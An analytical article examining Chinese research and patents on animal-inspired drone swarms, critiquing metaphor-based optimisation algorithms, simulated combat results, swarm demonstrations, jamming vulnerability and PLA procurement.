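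Some methods combine the two approaches. He Ming and colleagues' 2026 review of animal-inspired swarms describes methods in which people write the rules and reinforcement learning tunes them. For example, a rule might tell a hawk to consider how close a dove is to it and to the target. An engineer could set the weight of each factor, or a program could partly train the hawks by finding good weights through thousands of simulated battles.

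The phrase "competitive learning" in the title of the May 2021 Beihang application doesn't necessarily mean that the drones learn skills they can use in the next battle. In search algorithms of that type, the program typically solves the problem at hand by comparing two candidate solutions and moving the worse one towards the better one.

Handwritten rules aren't necessarily worse than trained ones. They are easier to interpret, though less likely to produce a tactic the designers hadn't thought of. But because this method's rules were handwritten, the 5.3-second result in the newspaper's example is not evidence of progress in machine learning.

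### How large an advance

Chin quoted an outside expert, the American drone researcher Justin Bradley, on the Beihang work. Bradley judged its flight modelling more realistic than that in similar studies but considered it a minor advance.

Both parts of that verdict fit the 2023 paper. Treating a drone as an aircraft that has to turn is better than treating it as a point. But aerospace engineers have long used models with six degrees of freedom, for instance in flight simulators, so only the use of one in a swarm game is new. Such a model describes how an aircraft moves, but doesn't by itself account for whether the drone can see its opponent or whether its radio works.

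Duan's group has since worked on part of that gap. A hawk needs an estimate of the dove's position and speed to calculate an interception time. In *Association Tracking Control of UAV Swarms Based on Harris Hawks' Surrounding Behavior*, Sun, Su and Duan (2026) propose a way for several drones to track a moving swarm when each can measure only the direction to its targets, not the distance. Drones at different angles can combine their measurements, so the method keeps them spread out around the swarm, as Harris's hawks spread out around their prey. They again tested the method in numerical simulations, and submitted the paper in September 2025, about a year and a half after the April 2024 grant.

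Another later paper, *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense* (Yue and Zhang, 2025), suggests a limit in how the game treats the attackers. It considers a defender that has several sites to protect and doesn't know which one each attacker is heading for. Homing pigeons are a poor model for that problem because a pigeon has one home, so Yue and Zhang have hawks hunt rabbits instead, and use an auction to assign the most threatening attackers first. They report more efficient pursuit than in the hawk-pigeon game, again in simulation. Other researchers have thus taken the hawk-pigeon game seriously enough to compare their own methods with it, and each new method beat the previous one in tests that its inventors designed.

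Researchers outside China and outside military laboratories also study this problem. In *Aerial Swarm Defense using Interception and Herding Strategies*, Chipade and Panagou of the University of Michigan study how to protect a circular area from many kinds of swarm attack. Their method has defenders intercept some attackers and herd others. The work was funded by a research centre that the US National Science Foundation and industry jointly support.

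### How simulated drones became real ones

Several accounts of the Wall Street Journal's article imply that Beihang flew real drones. BGR reported that the hawks "neutralized their dove counterparts in just 5.3 seconds" and did not mention a simulation. BGR's next sentence describes a PLA demonstration with 200 drones, so a reader could easily think the two belonged to the same programme. DroneXL, in an article based on BGR's, wrote that the result was achieved "in controlled testing", but later referred to "simulated hawks".

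*Hawk-Inspired Drones*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua that credits another outlet, TSN.ua, reports that "hawks were able to eliminate all pigeons" in a five-on-five experiment. It attributes the result to "natural avian instincts". Someone who read only that passage might conclude that live hawks had killed live pigeons.

The most serious error is in *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the entry, China is "actively" testing and deploying these swarms. The Beihang simulation isn't evidence of deployment, and Stewart and Chen's 2025 study found no public evidence of a fully operational Chinese swarm. An AI program wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the database doesn't represent its official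 views.

Two American teams flew real drone swarms against each other in February 2017. Chagoya's *NPS, Academic Partners Take to the Skies in First-Ever UAV Swarm Dogfight* describes the contest between the Naval Postgraduate School and the Georgia Tech Research Institute at Camp Roberts, a military site in California. Each team brought its own tactics, so neither could program its opponent's behavior. The aircraft also had to cope with real weather and radio links, which a simulation includes only if its programmers add them. The Georgia Tech Research Institute called it the first live engagement between two drone swarms, but conceded that such a friendly encounter may not have counted as an old-fashioned dogfight.

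## What do wolves, ants, coyotes and whales contribute?

BGR wrote that Chinese researchers have "trained AI systems on" ants, sheep, coyotes and whales as well as hawks. The phrase conflates three kinds of work, only one of which has to involve training. Some engineers copy the rules that animals seem to follow when they move in groups, as Beihang's team did with hawks and doves. Others search for good plans with algorithms that are named after animals but need not resemble them. Still others train drones by reinforcement learning, with moves or rewards based on animal behaviour.

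### Flocking rules and the wolf-pack patent

Many of the movement rules go back to a paper on computer animation. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) animates a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path, by making each one react to its neighbours. *Boids*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks teaching page, reduces the method to three rules. Each bird steers away from any neighbour that is too close (separation), matches its neighbours' average velocity (alignment), and moves towards their average position (cohesion).

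Suppose a drone is flying north and has three neighbours 2, 10 and 12 metres to its east, all flying north-east. Separation pushes it west, away from the nearest one. Cohesion pulls it east, towards the neighbours' average position 8 metres away, and alignment turns it north-east. The drone multiplies each of these by a weight the designer has chosen, then adds the results. It needs information only about its neighbours, so the flock doesn't depend on a leader. The three rules contain no goal, so engineers have to add something else to make the group head for a destination or fight.

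Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior* (2019) models drone-swarm combat on how wolves round up prey. CNIPA published the application, CN110069076A, in July 2019, too early for that document to be among the newspaper's 930. Its twelve inventors include Duan, Ruan and Tong, who later worked on hawk-and-dove methods.

The program first sets up the battle and estimates the threats. It then works out how the drones should surround their targets ("wolf situation learning" in the machine translation). Finally, it converts this into a formation and steers the drones into place.

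In the worked example, seven drones surround three targets at a distance of 50 metres. A target detects any drone within 60 metres and tries to escape. If the seven drones spread out evenly around one circle, each would be about 43 metres from the next, so they would have to close a gap quickly or hit a target before it slipped through. Encirclement is also harder in the air than on the ground, because the prey can climb or dive. The example gives each target a desired altitude, which presumably keeps the problem closer to the two-dimensional one wolves face.

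The inventors say they want a formation because disorderly combat among many drones makes the situation confusing and the results hard to evaluate. That is as much a problem for the people designing and testing the method as for anyone using it in battle.

### How pigeons search for a plan

A metaheuristic is a general search procedure that looks for a good solution to a hard problem, though not necessarily the best one. Duan and a colleague introduced one called pigeon-inspired optimisation in 2014, and Sun and colleagues used a version of it in their 2025 paper on air combat. To see how it works, suppose three drones have to visit three sites, one each. The table gives the distances in kilometres.

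| | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Drone C | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Each "pigeon" in the search is a complete plan, not a drone. One simple way to write a plan is to give every drone a number and send the drone with the lowest number to X, the next to Y and the highest to Z. Pigeon 1 has 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C, which sends A to X, B to Y and C to Z, for a total of 16 km. Pigeon 2 has 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, which sends B to X, C to Y and A to Z, for a total of 20 km.

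Pigeon 1 has the better plan, so pigeon 2 moves towards it. The first stage of the search, named after the pigeon's sense of direction, uses two formulas:

V(new) = V(old) × e^(−Rt) + r × (X(best) − X(old))

X(new) = X(old) + V(new)

Here X is a pigeon's set of numbers, V is its velocity, r is a random number between 0 and 1, and R controls how quickly the old velocity fades as the number of rounds, t, increases. If pigeon 2 starts at rest and r is 0.5, it moves halfway to pigeon 1 and ends up with 0.55, 0.3 and 0.7. Under the new plan, B goes to X, A to Y and C to Z, for a total of 13 km. This is the best of the six possible plans, and neither pigeon started with it.

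The second stage imitates pigeons that recognise landmarks near home. In each round the program discards the worse half of the pigeons and calculates the centre of the rest, giving more weight to better plans. The remaining pigeons then move towards that centre. The search narrows quickly, which suits air combat, but the pigeons may all gather around a good plan and miss the best one. Sun and colleagues call this the method's main weakness.

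Choosing among six plans doesn't require a pigeon-inspired algorithm. But there are 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten sites, one to each site, and more than two billion billion ways to assign 20 drones to 20 sites. Exact methods can still handle this simple version of the problem, so a metaheuristic is mainly worth trying on harder ones, such as when several drones have to attack the same target. The number of simulated pigeons doesn't have to match the number of drones, so the algorithm could use 50 pigeons to plan for three drones.

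### Ants, whales and coyotes

Ant colony optimisation could solve the same problem. Each simulated ant builds a plan by choosing a site for one drone after another. The program then marks the choices in good plans, much as real ants mark a good route with scent, so later ants are more likely to repeat them. If an ant finds the 13 km plan, later ants become more likely to choose "B to X". The marks fade over time, so the search can recover from an early mistake. Marco Dorigo and two colleagues published the original version in 1996.

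The whales in BGR's list probably come from an algorithm too, since whales offer no obvious lesson for air combat. *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) traces the whale optimisation algorithm to a 2016 paper by Seyedali Mirjalili and Andrew Lewis, then at Griffith University in Australia. The algorithm is modelled on humpback whales, which trap fish by swimming round them and blowing bubbles. Its candidate plans move towards the best plan found so far, sometimes along a spiral. By June 2022 the 2016 paper had 5,407 citations on Google Scholar, and Mirjalili's earlier grey wolf optimiser had 8,468.

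Juliano Pierezan and Leandro dos Santos Coelho introduced the coyote optimisation algorithm in Brazil in 2018. It divides the candidate plans into packs and adjusts each plan based on the best one in its pack and on the pack as a whole. The whale and coyote algorithms were both designed for general optimisation, not for controlling weapons, and a Chinese engineer could find them in the open literature.

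Some mentions of coyotes may refer to wolves. In their section on dividing targets among drones, Sun and colleagues attribute an earlier method to the hunting behaviour of the grey wolf, then refer in the next sentence to "the coyote group's hunting behavior". The Chinese word for coyote, 郊狼, contains the word for wolf, so a loose translation could easily confuse the two.

The formula that follows gives the probability that a drone will join an attack. This probability rises with the reward for the target and falls with the time the drone would take to get there. The formula has little to do with either animal. Researchers in the 1990s used one of nearly the same form to model how ants and other social insects divide work.

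### Old methods in new words

Specialists in optimisation have complained about these names for more than a decade. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, described a "tsunami" of supposedly novel methods based on metaphors and warned that they could lead the field away from scientific rigour. Part of the complaint is that no animal seems too far-fetched to name a method after, but the more serious concern is that a new vocabulary can hide an old method.

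Camacho-Villalón and colleagues tested that charge on six widely cited algorithms. They rewrote each one in ordinary mathematical terms, compared it piece by piece with older techniques, and found no new ideas. The grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly and bat algorithms reuse concepts from particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995. The antlion algorithm reuses evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s that repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the best.

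Pigeon-inspired optimisation is not one of the six, but anyone can make the same comparison. In the standard particle swarm method, the velocity formula is:

V(new) = w × V(old) + a × r₁ × (P − X(old)) + b × r₂ × (L − X(old))

P is the best plan that this particle has found, and L is the best that its neighbours have found. The designer chooses the weights w, a and b, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. Setting a to zero removes the particle's memory of its own best plan. If, in addition, every particle is a neighbour of every other, b equals one, and w shrinks with time, the result is the first-stage pigeon formula. The second stage, which drops the worse half and averages the rest, looks much like the selection and recombination steps in evolution strategies. Combining the two stages may have been useful, but very little of the mathematics is specific to pigeons.

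The plain pigeon method also did badly when Sun and colleagues compared several methods on a single manoeuvre decision. It improved slowly and settled on a poor answer. Particle swarm optimisation did much better, and the team's own version, which adds a neural network, did best. The network learns from moves that improved earlier plans and then proposes new ones. The team reports that its version had an average win rate 36.7% higher than that of similar algorithms in simulated combat. These results suggest that the improvement came from the network, which might have helped a particle swarm just as much.

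The "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They give no reason to expect that a particular new method will suit a particular problem, such as assigning drones to targets. Inventors of new metaheuristics often cite the theorems to defend their methods, arguing that because no method is always best, there is always room for another. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this a misunderstanding.

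The critics accept nature as a source of ideas. In *Beyond metaphors*, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026) recognise ant colony optimisation, evolutionary algorithms and a method based on the cooling of metals as novel. Dorigo has a personal interest in ant colony optimisation because he helped invent it, but the case against the algorithms they reject rests on equations that readers can check. The three now put the number of metaphor-based algorithms at more than 500, and want researchers to let software assemble and test new methods.

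There is a good reply to the critics, though it applies to different work from what they criticize. In their 2026 review, He and colleagues argue that central control of a swarm is feasible in theory but fails in practice when the swarm is large and faces strong interference. A flock of birds stays together without a commander and keeps flying if it loses some members, so engineers who want drones to do the same have good reason to study birds. In 2018, a team led by Gábor Vásárhelyi in Hungary published a test in which 30 drones flocked outdoors without a central computer.

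That argument supports movement rules like Reynolds's, but not a whale algorithm that plans routes on a single computer, where an older search method might work as well. Stewart found only two filings up to March 2023 that used emergent coordination, so the argument also applies to only a small part of the patent record, at least up to that date.

An engineer could apply any of 500 named algorithms to any of, say, five swarm problems, such as assigning targets or planning routes. That makes 2,500 possible patent applications, even if no one modifies an algorithm. Many could pass the novelty test, though fewer would pass the stricter test of inventiveness. A large number of such applications could therefore reflect how many people are filing much more than how many ideas they have. The number of patents granted would be a better guide to the number of ideas, though still a rough one.

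An unoriginal planner based on particle swarm optimisation could still assign targets well for the PLA, whatever its inventors called it. The critics object to a lack of novelty and poor testing, which weakens a claim that China is inventing new kinds of AI more than a claim that it is learning to coordinate drones.

Readers also cannot tell from the animal named in a filing whether its methods are metaheuristics. Beihang University's May 2021 application combines a model of how the drones move in combat with a pigeon-inspired search that assigns their targets. Only the search is a metaheuristic, but both parts appear under the pigeon label.

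### Reinforcement learning with wolf-like moves

Learning is central to other Beihang work. *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation* (Chi et al., 2023) combines wolf hunting, Reynolds's rules and reinforcement learning. The team's affiliations include the Defense Innovation Institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

In the simulation, a single enemy drone approaches a base. The defenders win if four of them get within range of it at the same moment, before it comes close enough to detect the base. Each defender repeatedly chooses from nine moves. Five come from a description of wolves hunting in Yellowstone National Park: approach, circle clockwise, circle anticlockwise, attack and retreat. Three are separation, alignment and cohesion, and the last is to do nothing. People defined these moves, and the program learned when to use each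 one.

The drones earned the largest reward for winning. They also earned smaller ones for getting near the enemy and spreading out around it, because a program rewarded only for winning may go so long before its first reward that it learns nothing.

After 45,000 practice battles, the drones won 97% of the time. Drones that could only move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, won 89%. The eight-point difference doesn't show that imitating wolves helped, because the more successful drones could steer straight at the enemy or at the place where it was likely to be next, and an engineer who knew nothing about wolves could have added those moves.

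Under the team's rules, four drones must be in range at once to win, so a group needs at least four. The team justifies its groups of four by citing a study of Yellowstone wolves hunting elk, in which success stopped rising once a group had more than four members. But if the rules had required six drones in range, groups of four could not have won, regardless of how wolves hunt.

Dividing the swarm into groups does shorten training, which usually takes much longer as a swarm grows because there are many more possible combinations of moves. Chi and colleagues trained one group of four drones and then used three copies of it, so training would take the same time for 12 drones or 120. Each group guards its own zone. When the enemy enters a zone, that group uses what it learned in training, while the others follow an ordinary control formula that keeps them between the enemy and the base.

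The 12 drones won 91% of battles against an enemy with 2.5 times their maximum acceleration. Against an enemy with three times their maximum acceleration, they won 53%, while a single group of four won 2%. Twelve drones should probably do better than four even without grouping, so this result doesn't separate the benefit of grouping from the benefit of numbers. Separating them would have required a test of 12 ungrouped drones.

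The simulated battle was also very simple. A single enemy followed a fixed formula, and all the drones moved on a flat plane and knew one another's positions without delay. In the recorded examples, the defenders' top speed was 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. Chi and colleagues acknowledged that the model was simplified and planned to test the method in real flight.

He and colleagues describe how the field has developed since. They distinguish three ways of combining animal models with deep reinforcement learning and compare two examples of each.

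| Approach | What the program learns | Drones in the two examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | The best settings for rules that people wrote | 32 and 12 | Training is unstable in large swarms |
| Learned rules | The rules themselves, guided by animal-inspired rewards | 3 and 60 | The results are hard to interpret |
| Roles and levels | How to divide the swarm into roles and act within them | 20 and 8 to 10 | The levels are hard to coordinate |

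Chi's method falls between the first two rows, because people wrote the moves but the program worked out the tactics. It used as many drones as one of these examples and more than two others did, so these examples aren't evidence that swarms in such studies have grown steadily.

In a 2019 German study, a program rewarded 60 agents for surviving, and they formed flocks without being given Reynolds's rules. If training can produce flocking by itself, engineers may eventually have less reason to copy it from birds. For now, handwritten rules can still limit what a trained swarm will do. He and colleagues propose using animal models to provide starting strategies and safety boundaries, which reinforcement learning then refines. They list more realistic simulators and field tests among the remaining work.

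### Eagle eyes and fruit-fly eyes

A swarm that follows any of these rules has to see its neighbours and its enemies, and some researchers turn to animals for that as well. At a drone conference he chaired in Beijing on 5 July 2025, Duan named perception, control and communication networks among the problems that drones still face, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025). He picked out two techniques on show there, one modelled on the eagle's eye and the other on animals' use of polarised light. Some insects navigate by the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which a drone could also use if an enemy jammed its satellite navigation.

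Duan said China was moving from following other countries in this area to keeping pace with them or even leading. As the conference's chairman and a leading researcher in the field, he had reasons to give a favourable assessment. *2025 年无人机热点回眸*, a review of the year in drone technology by Duan, Mei and colleagues, also describes a move towards deeper coordination and perception.

Duan's group has long studied eagle vision. It published an eagle-inspired method for landing drones in 2020 and one for recognising small targets at sea in 2021. A more recent Beihang paper, *Siamese tracking algorithm for UAVs based on biological eagle eye*, is about tracking an object in drone video. A Siamese tracker uses two copies of the same neural network, one to process a picture of the target and the other to process each new frame, and looks for the best match. The Beihang version adds a training method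 that imitates how stimuli compete for an animal's attention. The network was trained by ordinary machine learning, using images rather than data from eagles. It beat other Siamese trackers on six sets of test data.

BGR reports that Beihang researchers trained AI systems to mimic the eyes of fruit flies as well as eagles, though Huanqiu's short account of Duan's remarks does not mention the flies. Electronics360's *Scientists develop insect-inspired eye that guides robots using vision, scent* (2026) describes an artificial compound eye built by another Chinese institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The device is modelled on the fruit fly's eye and is about the size of an insect's. It has a wider field of view than an ordinary drone camera, which could help a drone avoid obstacles, and it can also detect smells.

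## How does the filing timeline compare with the swarms China has shown?

The earliest filing in the CASI survey came from Changchun University of Science and Technology in 2009, seven years before Chinese state media celebrated a flight of 67 drones during the 2016 Zhuhai air show. A chart in the survey shows filings rising after the mid-2010s, around the time of the first big Chinese flights.

The PLA was also funding swarm research by then. In a 2017 article for the Jamestown Foundation, the analyst Elsa Kania reported that the PLA's Equipment Development Department had issued funding guidelines in August 2016 that included "bee swarm" drones, with topics such as self-organising networks, positioning and resistance to jamming. In 2017 a fund for defence laboratories backed a project on using deep learning to plan a swarm's tasks. Many filings deal with similar subjects, so military demand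 probably contributed to the rise, as did the patent subsidies local governments still paid at the time.

Such work appears in patents only after a long delay. If a team won funding under the 2016 guidelines and filed a patent application a year later, the application would normally have been published in February 2019. At the average examination speed, the patent would have been granted in October 2020, more than four years after the PLA asked for the research.

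A demonstration can become public the day it happens. If CETC, the military electronics conglomerate, had filed a patent application when it revealed its 67-drone flight in November 2016, the application would normally have been published 18 months later, in May 2018. By then CETC had flown a swarm of 119 drones.

| Year | Filings and research funding | Swarm flights and equipment |
|---|---|---|
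| 2009 | Earliest filing in the CASI survey | |
| 2015 | | US Naval Postgraduate School flies 50 drones |
| 2016 | PLA guidelines fund "bee swarm" research | US Navy jets release 103 drones; CETC reveals a flight of 67 |
| 2017 | | CETC flies 119 |
| 2019 | CNIPA publishes Beihang's wolf-pack application | |
| 2020 | | CETC has flown 200 by this year |
| 2021 | CNIPA publishes two Beihang applications on swarm combat | |
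| 2023 | CASI survey counts 160 military-linked filings | |
| 2024 | CNIPA grants the hawk-and-dove patent | Truck-mounted launcher for 48 drones |
| 2025 | | Jiutian mother ship makes its first flight |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal counts at least 930 military-linked filings | PLA university claims control of over 200 drones by one soldier; CETC's Atlas system claims up to 96 |

### Record flights

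CETC seems to have chosen its early numbers with American ones in mind. The US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones together in 2015, and CETC beat that with 67. The US Navy flew 103 Perdix drones a month before CETC's announcement, but the Pentagon didn't publicise that test until January 2017. Five months later CETC flew 119. Kania thought Chinese tests had "seemingly deliberately" followed American ones with larger numbers, but found it difficult to compare how sophisticated the two countries' swarms were. The flights are good evidence that CETC wanted a record, but much weaker evidence of what its swarms could do in a war.

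The 2016 publicity also mixed film with animation. CETC reported that its 67 drones coordinated without a central controller. Chinese media showed a computer-generated sequence of a swarm hunting for a missile launcher and diving into it.

The number of drones in the air can be a poor guide to a swarm's abilities. China Military Online's *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary of PLA* (2026) reports a light show over Changchun on 9 November 2026 with about 15 times as many drones as any Chinese military swarm described here. In a typical light show, a computer plans every drone's path beforehand and each drone follows its path without communicating with the others, so the display is not a swarm.

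The Asian Age (2023) reports that CETC had flown 200 fixed-wing drones by 2020 and claimed in a video that year to have successfully tested a "barrage swarm". The January 2026 test used "more than 200" drones, so the size of the swarms China has publicised barely changed in about five years, while military-linked institutions published hundreds of filings. The newer demonstrations put more emphasis on dividing roles, picking out targets and coping with jamming, which are much harder for outsiders to check than the number of drones.

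### Demonstrations since 2024

The Swarm-2 launch vehicle, which bears CETC's logo, debuted at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. In *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, Zhao (2026) calls the show the only regular event where the public can see Chinese military hardware up close. Visitors could therefore confirm that the vehicle existed, but not that its drones could coordinate.

Chin's article mentioned a 2024 test in which a truck-mounted system launched up to 48 fixed-wing drones, according to the blog post *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026). State broadcaster CCTV claimed the system could launch 200. A Swarm-2 vehicle also holds 48 drones, but other reports refer to a "Swarm I", so there may be two related vehicles.

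In December 2025 Chinese state media reported the first flight of Jiutian, a large drone meant to carry smaller ones and release them in the air. A first flight tests whether the carrier can fly, not whether it can release a swarm or whether the released drones would coordinate.

On 20 January 2026, four days before Chin's article appeared online, CCTV broadcast details of a test by the National University of Defense Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports the claim that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. At 48 drones per vehicle, that would require at least five vehicles. The drones had been trained in simulators and real flights, and could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones coordinate through "autonomous negotiation", which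 sounds like the consensus model that Stewart found most often in the filings. Rediff relied on the South China Morning Post, which relied on CCTV, so all three reports depend on CCTV's account.

On 25 March 2026, CCTV released footage of CETC's Atlas system, which consists of a Swarm-2 vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the system scouts three similar-looking targets at a test range, identifies one as a command vehicle and launches drones, one of which hits it. Guessing would pick the right target one time in three, so a single success is weak evidence that the system can recognise targets. Five successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, because guessing would produce them only once in 243 attempts.

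CCTV also claims that one operator can control up to 96 Atlas drones, the load of two vehicles. It describes footage that includes launches, drones in flight and an animation of a swarm, but doesn't say how many drones flew. A vehicle launches one drone every three seconds, so launching all 48 takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the first drone could be 4.2 km away when the last one leaves. The early drones would have to circle or take a longer route for them all to arrive together.

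Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational* calls the footage important because it shows the whole process and not only the hardware. That fairly describes what was new, but the article uses CCTV's pictures, so it doesn't independently confirm that the system worked.

Some evidence of use comes from training. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, describe CCTV footage of a navy unit practising against several waves of low-flying attack drones in January. They argue that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training rather than an occasional exercise. Regular training is better evidence of adoption than a display, but the drones in this exercise represented enemy drones, and several drones can attack at once without coordinating.

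Chinese meteorologists later used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul as it made landfall, CCTV reported in July 2026. The flights suggest that some Chinese swarms can work in bad weather, but they don't show whether the swarms can handle an enemy's attempts to deceive them.

More displays were due at the next Zhuhai show, scheduled for 7 to 13 December 2026. Liang's *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026) describes a new version of Hongshan, a control system from another state company. The 2024 version focused on coordinated swarm flights, while the new one also covers defence against drones and can connect different types of uncrewed vehicle. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) describes the show as an effort to display strength at home and abroad, partly to promote exports.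 Exhibitors therefore have good reason to present their systems as ready for use.

### Matching a filing to a flight

No public source seems to link any particular filing to a swarm that China has shown. That includes the hawk-and-dove patent.

The National University of Defense Technology is a plausible place to look for a match, since it had ten filings in the CASI survey and later showed a swarm. An analyst could compare the inventors' names with those of the engineers in CCTV's reports. Xiang Xiaojia would be a useful name to search for, but Zhang Wei, the engineer in the Atlas footage, would be much less useful because thousands of people in China share that name.

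Even finding the right inventor wouldn't settle the matter, because a film shows what drones do, not how they decide to do it. Three drones that fly to three different targets may have divided the targets by auction or followed a central planner's orders, and both methods would look the same from the ground. The software may also be secret.

The publication delay also makes it harder to match filings to swarms. If engineers had filed an application on the Swarm-2 system in October 2024, just before its debut, CNIPA would normally have published it in April 2026, after the Atlas footage and about three months after the newspaper's count. The 930 filings may therefore not include the most relevant ones.

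Patents are more useful for finding out who works on swarms. In 2017, Kania used them, along with published research, to name seven such organisations, including Beihang and CETC. CETC later built Atlas, but it had already flown two record-setting swarms, so its continued work on swarms was predictable without its patents.

### Radio links and jamming

According to the blog's summary of Chin's article, swarms are vulnerable because they depend almost entirely on radio links between the drones, which electronic attacks can easily disrupt. A jammer transmits noise on the receiver's frequency, and whether a message gets through depends largely on how strong it is compared with the noise at the receiver.

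In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator is 20 km from a drone, a jammer is 2 km from it, and both use similar antennas. The operator's signal has to travel ten times as far, so a 1-watt signal from the jammer is as strong at the drone as a 100-watt signal from the operator. If a neighbouring drone is transmitting from 100 metres away, the jammer is 20 times as far away and would need 400 times the neighbour's power to match its signal.

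Drones in a tightly packed swarm might therefore stay in contact with each other after losing contact with their operator, which is a practical reason to let them decide among themselves. But packing drones closely makes them more vulnerable to weapons that cover an area. Morris and colleagues report that the Chinese arms maker Norinco claims its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000 can stop small drones and swarms up to 3 km away with high-power microwaves. Microwaves can disable a drone's electronics, so software that copes without radio would not protect against them.

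CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* finds that Chinese defence experts worry about whether the PLA could maintain communications in a high-intensity conflict. Few of the military-linked filings in Stewart's survey were mainly about degraded conditions, though others may deal with lost links.

By 2026, resistance to jamming had become a selling point. Xiang told CCTV that when the university tested its anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference, the drones could still plan their own routes and search an area together. In a video quoted by Hosford, CETC's engineers claimed that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone sector make this somewhat more credible, and they may, but firms that want to sell drones all have the same reason to make the claim. The reports of these tests also omit the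 jammer's power and its distance from the drones, so readers can't tell how hard the tests were.

### The May 2026 simulation

The Northwestern Polytechnical University team that reported a 100% kill rate was working on this problem. In its method, as DroneXL describes it, the drones represent the battlefield as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Radar sites, ridges, jammers and friendly drones are different kinds of point, and a link might record that a ridge blocks a radar's view. The program updates the graph as things move. If the drones lose sight of a target, they infer its position from the terrain, its earlier movements and what they last saw.

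Terrain can make this much easier. Suppose a drone loses sight of a truck with a top speed of 10 metres per second. After 30 seconds the truck could be anywhere within 300 metres, an area of about 0.28 square kilometres. If it can't leave the road, the drone has only 600 metres of road to search. After two minutes the area is 4.5 square kilometres and the stretch of road is 2.4 kilometres. The estimate gets worse the longer the truck stays out of sight, and a driver who expects this could stop in a tunnel.

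Two drones that last saw the truck at different moments may reach different conclusions, and if they have also lost their radio link, they can't compare them. Both might then search the same stretch of road and leave the other end uncovered.

DroneXL calls a perfect score "a claim about the simulator as much as the software". The simulated targets can hide only in ways the programmers thought of. A perfect score also doesn't show where the method would fail. A more useful test would measure how long the interruption could last before the drones began to lose their targets.

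DroneXL considers the team's aim more important than its score because jamming has been a cheap and reliable defence against drones in Ukraine. The paper is good evidence that at least one of the Seven Sons is trying to overcome that defence, but not that anyone has put the method into a real drone.

### CETC's test of a useful swarm

In September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article criticising people who are easily impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together". The institute argued that a display can look impressive without being effective in combat. Liang summarises the five capabilities the institute would assess instead, and its view of China's progress on each.

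| Capability | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says remains |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Keep a swarm of similar drones working after losses or interference | Do the same with mixed types when an enemy denies them communications |
| Situational awareness | Combine several drones' sensors to find and locate targets | Recognise small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decisions | Change formation, plan routes and divide tasks | Devise new tactics and adapt to an opponent |
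| Mission execution | Go from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordinate air, ground and sea systems across the services |
| Learning | Improve through reinforcement learning and practice against opponents | Keep learning without help during operations |

The planning row loosely matches the patent record by subject. Route planning and task allocation, which CETC says China has mastered, are among the main subjects of the filings that Stewart collected up to March 2023. Adapting to an opponent, which CETC says is still being explored, is the subject of the Beihang and Shenyang filings published in 2026. The match doesn't establish a link between documents, but it fits a pattern in which inventors file on a problem some years before a manufacturer claims to have solved it. CETC, a leading Chinese swarm builder, still considers the kind of problem in the hawk-and-dove method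 unsolved.

CETC sells drone swarms, so its list of achievements is partly advertising. Its admissions of unsolved problems are more credible because they could put off buyers, although a company that wants research money also has a reason to make them. The institute writes that mixed swarms still need breakthroughs, which seems inconsistent with its own publicity for Atlas, which CCTV described as using drones of different sizes with different payloads. The institute may mean a more demanding mixture, such as aircraft working with boats and ground vehicles.

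The institute also complained about duplicated work and too much attention to hype, and called for common standards and more realistic drills. Common standards might benefit a large state company more than its smaller rivals, but the complaint about duplication is plausible. It is another reason not to treat every filing as a separate advance.

### What the PLA is buying

Purchases are a firmer sign of intent than patents because they cost the buyer money. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, which covers an earlier CSET study of 343 contracts, points out that even armed forces have limited budgets, so their spending reveals their priorities.

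*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines a larger set of 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Most of the contracts were relatively small. An average contract could pay for software or a prototype, but hardly for a fleet of armed drones.

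CETC was among the three state companies that won the most contracts, and the Seven Sons were also among the leading winners, so some of the institutions that file swarm patents also receive PLA money for AI. But the contracts range from language models to logistics, and the totals do not show how much was spent on swarms. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, so a patent search limited to well-known defence institutions would miss many PLA suppliers.

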